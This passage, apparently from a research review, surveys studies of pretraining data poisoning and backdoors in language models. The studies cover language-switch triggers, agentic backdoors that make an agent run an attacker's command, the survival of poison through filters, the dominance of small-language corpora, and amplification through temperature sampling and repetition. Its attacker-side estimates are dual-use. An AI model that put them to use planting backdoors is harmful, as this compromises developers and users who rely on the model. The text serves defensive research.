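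Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches that followed. Going from 100 to 1,000 clean batches lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. In other runs, backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the team had mixed in the poison. The team tested only three mixtures, too few to explain the pattern.

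A short round of simulated safety training worked much better. After the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. This test is optimistic because the examples directly opposed the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that way.

### Gaperon: a test at realistic scale

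Twenty tokens per parameter is much less than developers now use. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly released family of English and French models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, so it was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The team planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One switches the model from English to French, and the other from English to German.

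Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples, and each sample was used once in training. The table shows how often the trigger worked on 1,000 new English documents.

| Model size | Switch to French | Switch to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

This is good evidence that training on trillions of clean tokens doesn't remove a backdoor. It doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough at this scale, because Godey and colleagues did not try a smaller number. The German trigger worked nearly as well as the French one, even though the team built the models for English and French. But the team only checked which language the models switched to, so the models may not have written good German.

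*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a follow-up that uses the Gaperon models, mentions that the Apertus developers also put harmless language-switching triggers into their pretraining data. Apertus trains on many small languages, so similar triggers in a future version could test those languages directly.

### Pretraining studies from 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behavior. Their poison was meant to make an AI agent working on a user's computer run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, adding the poison after FineWeb's filtering. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data.

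The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. This measure counts an attack as successful even if most attempts fail. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%. On requests without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

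In this experiment, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single run, and with 20 times as much poison the trigger worked slightly less often, on 0.8% of requests. The backdoor had not quite disappeared, but these results fall far short of a reliable attack with 250 documents.

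Graf and colleagues are the only ones in this group who ran poisoned text through real filters. Their planted comments had a 5.5% chance of surviving the English pipeline, compared with 7.2% for ordinary comments. The overall chance was 0.13% after accounting for whether a page accepts comments and whether text extraction keeps them. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus.

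The 5.5% survival rate also limits how much an attacker could gain from a language with no filters. Even if every page in that language survived, the ratio $s_L/s_E$ for this kind of text would be at most 18. The real limit is probably lower. The sampled pages came from a general crawl, and the English filters removed about 60% of the pages that reached them, presumably because many were not in English. Without that step, about 14% would have survived, and an attacker could gain at most a factor of about 7.

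Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which can remove some kinds of poison without screening for it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on planted text, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false claims about products.

In a separate experiment, the team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on English text that favored one company over a competitor. With 0.1% poison, the largest model chose the attacker's company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of the effect, with a difference of 7.4 points. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, so it is still unclear whether larger models retain poison better.

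The table compares the amounts of poison that had a clear effect in these studies. Most teams did not look for the minimum.

| Study | Planted behavior | Amount of poison | Language of the poison | Real filters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | About 1 million tokens | English | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 documents | Mainly English | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | About 4,100 samples | English and German | No |
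| Godey and colleagues | Switch to French or German | 25,600 samples each | English with French or German | None described |
| Hu and colleagues | Run a command | About 500,000 documents | English | No |
| Graf and colleagues | Favor a company | 0.001% of tokens, before fine-tuning | English | Only in a separate simulation |

### What 250 documents means for a small corpus

If the number of documents is what counts, a small language gives an attacker no discount, because 250 documents are needed whether the rest of the corpus has a thousand documents or a billion. What changes is the share of the language's text that is poisoned. Adding 250 documents to a corpus of 1,000 makes up a fifth of the result:

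$$\frac{250}{1{,}000 + 250} = 20\%$$

The table shows how this share changes with corpus size, and how likely a random sample of 50 documents is to include at least one poisoned document.

| Documents already there | Poisoned share | Chance of poison in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 71% |
| 1.2 million | 0.02% | 1% |

Many corpora in FineWeb2 are no larger than the one in the first row, and its Swahili corpus is the same size as the one in the last. Anyone who samples one of the smallest corpora would spot gibberish immediately but might miss a fluent article with a false claim in it, and in many of these languages nobody checks the text.

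The poison would also dominate what the model learns of the language. Its share of the text could be much larger than its share of the documents. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so if the 1,000 genuine documents were encyclopedia entries of 200 tokens each, the poison would supply about two thirds of the text. The genuine documents would also contain little to contradict it. In the German–English translation experiments, a few correct examples of a trigger made the attack much harder, but 1,000 genuine documents may not mention the poison's subject at all.

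Poison on this scale may not stay hidden. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when part of its pretraining data is corrupted. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $\Delta$ the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly follow

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

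where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Standard theory predicts $a = 2$, so that doubling the poison does four times the damage. In their training runs, $a$ was not a whole number, and it varied with the size of the model and the length of training. They didn't study separate languages, so the formula can't predict the damage from a corpus that is one-fifth poison. But a developer who tested the model in that language might well notice that it had become worse, at least if the poison was gibberish.

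The corpora that are easiest to dominate are probably the least useful for changing a model's English answers. A model whose training data includes only 1,250 documents in a language barely learns it, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that backdoors spread poorly from languages in which a model performs badly.

### How temperature sampling increases the weight of a document

The experiments count documents as if the model read each of them once, but temperature sampling can make it read documents in small languages many times. With $\alpha$ standing for $1/T$ in the earlier formula, a language with $n$ tokens gets a share of training proportional to $n^\alpha$. If $n_E$ is the number of English tokens and $n_L$ the number in the small language, the model sees each small-language text

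$$\frac{n_L^{\alpha}/n_L}{n_E^{\alpha}/n_E} = \left(\frac{n_E}{n_L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

times as often as each English text. Suppose there are $10^{12}$ English tokens and $10^8$ in the small language, a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

| $\alpha$ | English tokens per small-language token in training | How often the model sees each small-language text, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 time |
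| 0.7 | 631 | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 16 | 631 times |

The last row is realistic, since mT5 used $\alpha = 0.3$. Among more recent models, ModernELECTRA's square-root rule corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$, and the natural frequencies in Apertus correspond to $\alpha = 1$.

Adding poison to a small corpus only slightly increases the language's share of training. With $\alpha = 0.3$, making a corpus 25% larger raises its share by only about 7%. Each genuine document then appears about 14% less often during training, because the poison takes up part of that share.

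A model trained on the same text 631 times would mostly memorize it, so developers need to limit repetition. UniMax, a sampling method from Google researchers, caps the number of passes through any language's text and gives the unused share to larger languages. If the cap is ten passes and the model trains on its English text once, a document in a small language can have at most ten times the weight of an English one. For an attacker, this cap may matter more than the value of $\alpha$.

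Developers can also repeat documents within a language. FineWeb2's developers removed duplicates, then recommended repeating some of the remaining documents up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on how many copies of a page were on the web and how well pages with that many copies did in the quality filters. Godey and colleagues describe using FineWeb2's repetition weights for their English data, so the practice isn't limited to small languages. If a developer uses both kinds of repetition without an overall limit, the two factors multiply.

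It isn't clear whether training on one poisoned document ten times has the same effect as training once on each of ten different ones. If it does, 25 documents, each repeated ten times, might be enough where Souly and colleagues needed 250. Graf and colleagues provide some evidence that repetition works. They used only 40 different poisoned texts for each model, so even at the lowest poison rate, their largest model must have been trained on each one hundreds of times. That model favored the attacker's company 11.2 points more often than a clean model did. However, clean fine-tuning cut this to 2.3 points, and the planted preference had no trigger, unlike a backdoor. No published experiment seems to have compared repeated and different documents for a backdoor.

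### Clean data does not always dilute poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean text had no effect on poison, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report cases in which it makes the poison stronger. They had a model instructed to answer in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on these lists.

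The model never answered in German when trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, and training on them for longer had no effect. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. A similar effect appeared in a test where the poison was old-fashioned bird names instead of hidden signals in numbers. Adding modern bird names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%.

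Clarke and colleagues think that clean examples help the model work out what the planted behavior depends on. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so the model can't tell which of the two matters. Clean lists without the name show that it is the name. They express this in a simple model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

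Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% on their own and 76% when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean examples are unrelated ($q = 0$), the strength stays at 3%.

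Genuine text in a small language may resemble poison in that language more closely than English text does. Collecting more genuine text in the language would reduce the poison's share of the corpus, but might also make the trigger easier to learn. A developer who tested a suspicious corpus by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, but still end up with a backdoored model after mixing the corpus with other data.

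This result may not apply directly to web-scale training. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and a tiny image classifier, but did not test pretraining. General instruction data alone did not produce the German backdoor, and most web text has even less in common with a list of numbers. The model also needed about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents among billions are far rarer than that, unless temperature sampling repeats them many times.
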